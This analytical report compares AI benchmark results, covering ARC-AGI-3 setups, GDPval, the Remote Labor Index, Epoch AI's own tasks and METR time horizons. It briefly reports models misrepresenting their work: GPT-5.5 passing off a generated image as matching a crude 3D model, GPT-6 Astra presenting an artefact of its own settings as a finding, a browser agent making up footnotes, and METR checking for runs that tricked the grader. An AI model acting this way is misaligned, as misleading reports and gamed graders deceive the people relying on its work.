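ARC Prize's results page puts scores from the standard and adapted setups in one column without labels. The page shows a jump of 70 points in six weeks from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra, but the jump is about 32 points when both models use the standard setup. The setup also changes which model comes first, since GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by two points with the adapted setup and loses by 11 with the standard one.

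### What the adapted setup changed

The adapted setup gives a model a better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 pictures. One level in the public games takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of the level before reaching the end.

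When OpenAI turned on two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the standard software, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on.

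ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on the level of reasoning effort, and at least 96.7% at every level with the adapted setup. The gain did not come from extra computing power, unlike o3's early FrontierMath score, which probably did. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, while the best standard run cost about $26,000.

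The main argument for the adapted setup is that it resembles what people use. OpenAI applies both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, whereas Meta's advertised rating for Llama 4 came from a version that customers couldn't get. The adapted setup also makes the comparison with people fairer, because a human player doesn't forget all previous reasoning after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted the settings on these grounds. He objects to software built for the benchmark, but not to general settings available to every customer.

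The main argument against testing models with their companies' memory features is that these features differ, so a higher score may reflect them more than the model. Testers also can't see what the retained reasoning contains. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup, deciding for itself what to write down.

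ARC Prize says in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it also changed its standard setup, rewriting the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, so scores from March 2026 are not strictly comparable with later ones.

The adapted score is the better guide to what a product can do, and by that measure GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is about 30 points too low. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, although it partly measures how well each model takes notes.

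Software built for the benchmark can raise scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a system in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the hidden games with the standard setup. The team ran the games with Opus first, used Fable to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

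This suggests that the low scores of early 2026 did not mean the models were incapable of such reasoning. But success on public games may not carry over to hidden ones. ARC Prize hired researchers to build similar software around three public games. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on a different game stayed at 0%.

### Training for the puzzles or learning new skills

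In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 of ARC-AGI and 7.8% on version 3. Such drops may show that the older score came from training aimed at the benchmark. Alternatively, version 3 may have tested skills that version 2 didn't, such as exploring and working out a goal, and models may have acquired those skills later.

The drop in scores between ARC-AGI versions can't by itself show whether benchmark scores overstated what models could do, because ARC Prize made each new version harder on purpose. A drop on fresh contest questions would be more informative. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score also came from the test setup.

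ARC Prize believes that developers trained heavily for the first two versions, whether or not they meant to. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a hidden question will probably resemble one the model has practised, even if nobody has leaked it.

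As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour each number stood for. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the benchmark does, so it had clearly seen ARC-AGI material in training. But public puzzles and discussions of them had been online for years, so the model could have learned the colours without being trained specifically for the benchmark. Knowing the colours also doesn't solve the puzzle.

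Small specialised systems are better evidence that targeted training can raise scores substantially. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to a network with about 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a frontier model has. It scored about 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. In the 2026 contest, an entry called Fields Model scored 91.25% on version 2's private puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. A system built for the contest can therefore score highly on version 2, so a high score doesn't by itself establish that a model reasons well in general.

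Other results support the view that models gained broader skills. Language models did badly on version 1 until developers trained them to reason at length before answering, a method that also improved their mathematics and programming. On version 3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its developers could have trained it on similar games, but a memorised solution would not work on hidden games with different mechanics. OpenAI also points to success in ordinary video games, including one released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. Those examples are weaker evidence because OpenAI chose them and did not report how many failures there were.

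The most direct test of whether Claude Opus 5 had become better at unfamiliar puzzles in general comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, where its score was 20 times as high as its predecessor's. Its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a game with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

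Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though it can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated regression, since Claude Opus 4.8 also beat Claude Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. The scoring formula may also explain part of the difference. If a model goes from five times as many actions as a person to twice as many as a person, its score rises from 4% to 25%, so a moderate improvement can look very large.

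Both readings are probably partly right. Claude Opus 5's gain on Witness suggests that it learned more than ARC-AGI-3's format, but its gain on ARC-AGI-3 was so much larger that the improvement is unlikely to have been entirely general. Nobody has published enough results on unfamiliar games to show how much of the ARC-AGI-3 gain was general, or whether both readings also apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

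### Saturation of public and hidden benchmarks

If leaked questions were the main reason scores rose, benchmarks with hidden questions should stay useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, checks whether they do, using 60 text-based benchmarks drawn mainly from AI developers' reports and widely cited papers. It defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable.

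The team measured saturation by comparing the highest score (*s*₁) with the fifth highest (*s*₅). It divided the gap by the gap's estimated standard error (*SE*), then converted the result to an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*SE*

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. On a benchmark with 500 questions, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of about 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. Scores of 95% and 85% give about 0.28, which counts as low.

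Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. Public and hidden benchmarks were similar in saturation and age, so Akhtar and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. In their joint analysis, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age was modest, however. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger benchmark has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index for the same gap between scores.

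The comparison of public and hidden benchmarks is weak evidence because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were hidden. With four benchmarks, a saturation rate of 50% would have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a large difference. The index also measures how close the top scores are to each other, not how fast they rose, so five models that all scored 10% would also get a high index.

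ARC-AGI's later history supports the finding. Akhtar and colleagues had named it as a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. By November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's results had scored exactly 98.5% on version 1, even though ARC Prize had never published the questions. The semi-private questions might have leaked through developers' servers, but Fields Model scored 91.25% on version 2's more closely guarded private set. Systems can therefore score above 90% without leaks, and leaks are a poor explanation for the general rise in scores.

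Hidden questions give much less protection against training on similar tasks, because a developer can generate practice material from the public examples alone. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated tuning to a fixed format helps push top scores closer together, but they can't distinguish this from real progress with their data. Scores on public and hidden benchmarks would also rise together if models became better at the skills being tested.

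## Tests of paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's own tasks

Bug fixes and puzzles are a small part of what employers pay for, so several organisations have built tests from office and freelance work. The results vary widely. By February 2026, professionals had judged the best model's work at least equal to a human expert's in 74% of comparisons on OpenAI's GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model had met that standard on 4% of freelance projects. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work they contain. Other tests differ mainly in whether they give partial credit.

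### Tasks from 44 occupations

To choose GDPval's occupations, OpenAI started with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Workers in the 44 resulting occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

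Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, any files needed to carry it out (about two thirds of tasks have at least one), and the professional's finished product. Reviewers checked that someone else in the occupation could do the task with the information provided. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

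*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task for an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model gets a client's request and a price spreadsheet, and has to produce a quote as an Excel file. The quote must meet certain World Health Organization standards, which the model has to find on the web.

GDPval's published scores come from 220 of its tasks, five per occupation. A professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the original study, every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model.

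The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Graders also disagreed often. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each pair of graders 1 point for the same verdict, 0 for opposite verdicts, and 0.5 when only one called a tie. The average was 71%. Graders who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%, so the professionals got only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The verdict on any single task is therefore unreliable. Random disagreement mostly averages out over nearly 2,000 comparisons, but a shared preference, such as one for attractive slides, would not.

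That possibility matters because appearance helped decide the first results. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions and calculating correctly. Because a rival's model came first, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI designed the benchmark to favor its own products.

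Some of GPT-5's losses had little to do with professional skill. Over half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. When the team told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6 might score higher, because it clearly beat another version of GPT-5.2 in Artificial Analysis's variant of the test. That variant uses an AI judge to compare models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how often a model matches a professional.

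Brand and Burnham found one way the task set could inflate scores. Models can search the web, and about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One task, for example, asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested later can look up what happened. Even if models won all of these tasks unfairly, this would raise their scores by no more than about five points.

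### Work that wins and work that needs no correction

Graders compare the model's report with one professional's version, so they may prefer the model's even if both contain a wrong figure. A useful report can also lose to a better one. A score of 74% therefore does not mean that a firm could use 74% of the model's work without checking it.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. These experts judged about 23% of it better than the human version and about 48% acceptable but weaker. They rated the remaining 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

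GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If everything that won was usable, about 82% of its work was at least acceptable, more than twice the win rate. The other 18% was unfit for use, and about 2% of the total would have been catastrophic. GDPval scores can therefore understate how often a model produces something useful, but a user can't tell from them which pieces of work are dangerous, so somebody has to read every piece.

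The paper estimates what this checking costs. Suppose a professional lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the professional would need alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so it worked about 90 times as fast as a person. With a win rate of 39%, however, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

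By the same formula, a model has to win about 28% of the time before using it saves any time. A win rate of 74% would make the professional about 1.8 times as fast, and a win rate of 100% about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing the work would still take 109 minutes.

These estimates could be too low or too high. The formula assumes that the professional starts from scratch after rejecting the model's work, although about half of GPT-5's losing work was acceptable and might have needed only some improvement. It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

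GDPval's requests also contain everything the model needs to know, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can fill in what a request leaves out, a part of office work that people find hard to write down. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in a file, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's private software, handling personal data or drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge. Even if a model's score of 74% is accurate, the model could do much worse in a job that consists largely of such tasks.

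### Freelance projects and the client's standard

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. The projects took an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $600, according to Brand and Burnham. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another wanted a song arranged for a particular list of instruments.

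The Remote Labor Index is not a representative sample of remote work. Its organisers chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design, architecture, video and audio.

A model receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work meets this standard.

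When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these later results:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results date from July 2026. With 240 projects, Claude Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about five points, so the rise since October 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

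Most of Fable 5's work still fell short. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, which a jeweller would notice. The organisers published three examples of its work and thought none of them would pass as finished.

### How much came from better test setups

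The test setup probably made the early scores too low. In the first round, models had one hour per project, and much of the software they needed wasn't installed. The organisers extended the time limit and added software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, but it scored only 4%.

The July results used a much more extensive setup. Each model ran in its own developer's coding agent, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, and had up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client might and sent it back for revision. According to the Center for AI Safety, this review helped because models tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

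The organisers changed the models and the setup at the same time, so the results give only a rough upper limit on the setup's contribution. If Claude Opus 4.8 was no better than the best agent of October 2025, the new setup would have raised the automation rate from 2.5% to 8.3%, which is 5.8 of the 13.3 points by which the record rose. The other 7.5 points are the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had the same tools. Claude Opus 4.8 was probably better than that agent, so the setup's share is likely to be less than half.

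This estimate is uncertain, partly because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50, although the organisers set the budgets so that few projects would reach the limit. A stronger model may also get more out of the same tools.

### An AI judge that accepted too much

Human evaluation of this work is slow and expensive, so the organisers also built an AI judge. It opened the model's and the freelancer's files in the relevant applications and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. They adjusted its strictness until its average for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' figure of 3.3%. They then tried it on two models it had never seen:

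| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's false acceptance rate must have risen sharply. For the earlier models it can't have been much above 3%. If the judge accepted everything the human evaluators accepted, it must also have accepted about 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable work to arrive at 17.9%, and more than that if it rejected any work the evaluators accepted. The standard correction for grading errors requires a fixed rate, so it would not work here.

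One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how bad work can get past a judge. The client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model that looked nothing like it. To notice the fake, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and operating such software is one of the things AI agents do worst.

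The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval came closer to matching human graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. But it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models.

### Why one test gave 74% and another 4%

Brand and Burnham compared both tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor built from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

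| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Office documents | Short text answers | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Relevant files among many irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs |
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them harder for AI | Freelancers had sold them to clients |
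| Grading | Experts compare with human work | An AI judge checks a list of criteria | Experts compare with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Differences between models don't explain the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index at the time, and it would probably have done at least as well as GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval.

Grading explains little of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both count work as a success if experts find it at least as good as a professional's. Models also get similar context, since both benchmarks supply all the necessary information and neither allows them to ask the client questions.

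Project length does not seem to be the main obstacle on the Remote Labor Index, because models were no less successful on long projects than on short ones. There was more reason to suspect length, since the average freelance project takes a person four times as long as a GDPval task, and win rates on GDPval were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The most likely remaining cause is the type of product. Language models are much better with text than with images, sound and 3D shapes, and much of the freelance work requires them to operate design software through its menus and buttons. The test setups made this harder. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop, for instance, doesn't run on the Linux computers provided, so the models had to use less capable programs. The organisers of the index found that models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled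 person can do quickly, but took only a few minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

This weakness is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can therefore both be roughly accurate. In early 2026, GDPval would have been more useful to a publisher wondering whether a model could draft market reports, and the Remote Labor Index more useful to an animation studio. Neither score measures the share of all paid work that AI could do. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on all three tests would mainly shift people's time from carrying out tasks to planning, delegating and checking, as had already happened with programmers.

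### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

Results also depend on how a test scores work that meets only some of the requirements. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives models office projects that would take a person several weeks. The information is spread across thousands of files, including emails, Slack messages, meeting transcripts and large data exports. A grader checks each piece of work against a list of criteria. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

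Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two ways of counting can be. Suppose that a task has *n* criteria and that a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its average partial score is *p*, but it meets all the criteria only with probability

*pⁿ*

A model that meets 90% of the criteria on tasks with 20 criteria each would fully solve about 12% of the tasks. It would have to meet 96.6% of the criteria to fully solve half of them. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model's score can therefore stay low for a long time as the model improves, then rise quickly.

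In practice, failures tend to occur together because one misread file can spoil several parts of a report, so more tasks are free of errors than the formula predicts. The general pattern still holds, and it holds for people too. By the same formula, a professional who meets 95% of the criteria would complete only 36% of such tasks perfectly. A score of 3% therefore sounds worse than it is to a reader who doesn't know how often a competent person would meet every criterion.

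The better scoring method depends on how the work will be used. If it goes directly to a customer, a single wrong total can make the whole report unusable, so the all-or-nothing score is the better guide. If an employee will edit the draft first, the partial score is more informative, but it weights all criteria equally even though some failures may take much longer to fix than others.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

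Epoch AI has tried to avoid the artificiality of benchmarks by giving models the work its employees do. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small first attempt in February, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks.

All three attempts failed. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the official version's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, copied the text of a finished article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes. Ho estimated that AI had a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of the year.

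Epoch AI ran a larger test in October. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Epoch AI says each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task, without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people graded AI models' work on Epoch AI's own tasks against the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Epoch AI would have rejected or requested changes to every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

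As with AA-Briefcase, scores on this test depend heavily on how they are counted. The best models scored 65% with partial credit and zero when only complete success counted. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean AI was 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria.

One research task shows why the missing criteria can be the important ones. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It capped their output so tightly that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. The code had run and the report was complete, but the main result was an artefact of the experiment's settings, and someone who read only the report could easily have believed it.

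Models did best on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to exercise judgment or pick up a style from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but whereas the human designer had made a simple chart, the model put so much information into its version that readers would have struggled to find the point.

The result of zero also partly reflects the choice of tasks. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop each task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always make models look incapable of the job. The evidence suggests that by October models could take over a few steps of Epoch AI's work, but none of the larger tasks in the test.

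*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Again, people graded the work of six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem.

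If the tasks and standards stayed comparable between the two rounds, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% within weeks, while OpenAI's did not change. Because the tasks have long lists of criteria, an average of 82% with no finished task is to be expected. Further gains of that size could soon turn some of the near misses into successes.

### The same index score but a 17-point gap

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the gap between them on Epoch AI's own tasks needs an explanation. To combine results from many benchmarks into this one number, Epoch AI estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *k* for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

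expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings in a similar way, but it compares models with one another rather than with benchmarks. The method lets Epoch AI compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and it prevents a high score on an easy benchmark from counting as much as a high score on a hard one.

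Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November, but as with Arena ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores can also change after publication. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in one Epoch AI analysis and 169 in Epoch's October 23 newsletter, presumably because new results had come in.

A single number can hide large differences in what models are good at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down by subject for that earlier pair of models:

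| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, but behind in programming. An index weighted toward subjects with checkable answers provides little evidence about which model designs a clearer chart or a more informative experiment. Two models could score the same on the index and very differently on Epoch AI's tasks, even if both results were accurate.

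OpenAI could have produced the same pattern by training its models more for the kinds of tests in the index, but nothing in the comparison shows that it did.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the October test had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 points would probably be real. If the standard deviation were 35 points, the standard error would be 10.6, and the gap could well be luck. With one attempt per task, a single bad run can also move a model's average by several points.

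The graders work for the organisation whose tasks they graded. People who will use a piece of research are well placed to judge whether it is good enough, but these graders' standards include house style and habits that another employer might not share. They may also be stricter than they realise, as the maintainers in METR's study were. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on his own drafts, so an employee's first attempt might also score below 100%.

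In November the research company SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a rival test of 206 tasks made with 14 specialist data suppliers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used it to test the same models and, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported a different winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, although they considered the model bad at software engineering.

The choice of work may explain the reversal. GDPval chooses tasks by each industry's share of GDP, which Kan and colleagues think is a mistake because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. GDPx therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate. It covers chip design, cybersecurity, biology, quantitative trading and seven other fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models for specialised work, but a GDPx score can't show how much of the economy's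 work AI could do, and its ranking may not hold for a small research group's charts and reports.

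## METR's time horizons compared with results on developers' own tasks

METR, which ran the maintainer study, also estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled people's working hours, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon is measured in hours, it can be compared with OpenAI's figures on how often AI agents finish its researchers' tasks. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded less often than a horizon of 8 hours or more would suggest, but differences in the tasks and in how the two organisations timed them could explain the whole gap.

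### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can grade.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times and grades its tasks. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible, using roughly the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Each model makes six attempts at each task, and staff look for attempts that tricked the grader.

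Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 8 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or 1.6 hours. At 1.6 hours, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so 5^*β* = 4 and *β* is about 0.86. On a 3-hour task, the odds are (8/3)^0.86, about 2.3 to 1, a 70% chance of success. On a 6-hour task, the chance is 56%.

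These percentages are averages over different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon also isn't the time a model spends working. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

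### How uncertain the estimates are

The estimates became much less precise in 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

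When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

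The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon matters less for short tasks. With the slope from the worked example, a 12-hour horizon gives a 77% chance of success on a 3-hour task. The ends of the interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, give 62% and 93%. The model could therefore probably do most of METR's 3-hour tasks, despite the uncertainty about its horizon.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, almost exactly as in the original analysis. For models released since 2023, however, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, so the estimate of recent progress depends a good deal on which tasks METR includes.

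Errors in the human timings affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis in November with those errors included. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores people's failed attempts. Counting them would make tasks look harder for people and raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's figures may be too low on this point.

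Another source of error is METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption holds fairly well above 30 minutes, so it is reasonable to use the formula for a 3-hour task.

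### OpenAI's results on its own research tasks

OpenAI published comparable figures on November 18, 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. They give the share of tasks that its agents completed without human help after its researchers delegated them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for two lengths of task. The last column shows what the formula gives for a model with an 8-hour horizon, using tasks of 3 and 6 hours:

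| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 70% |
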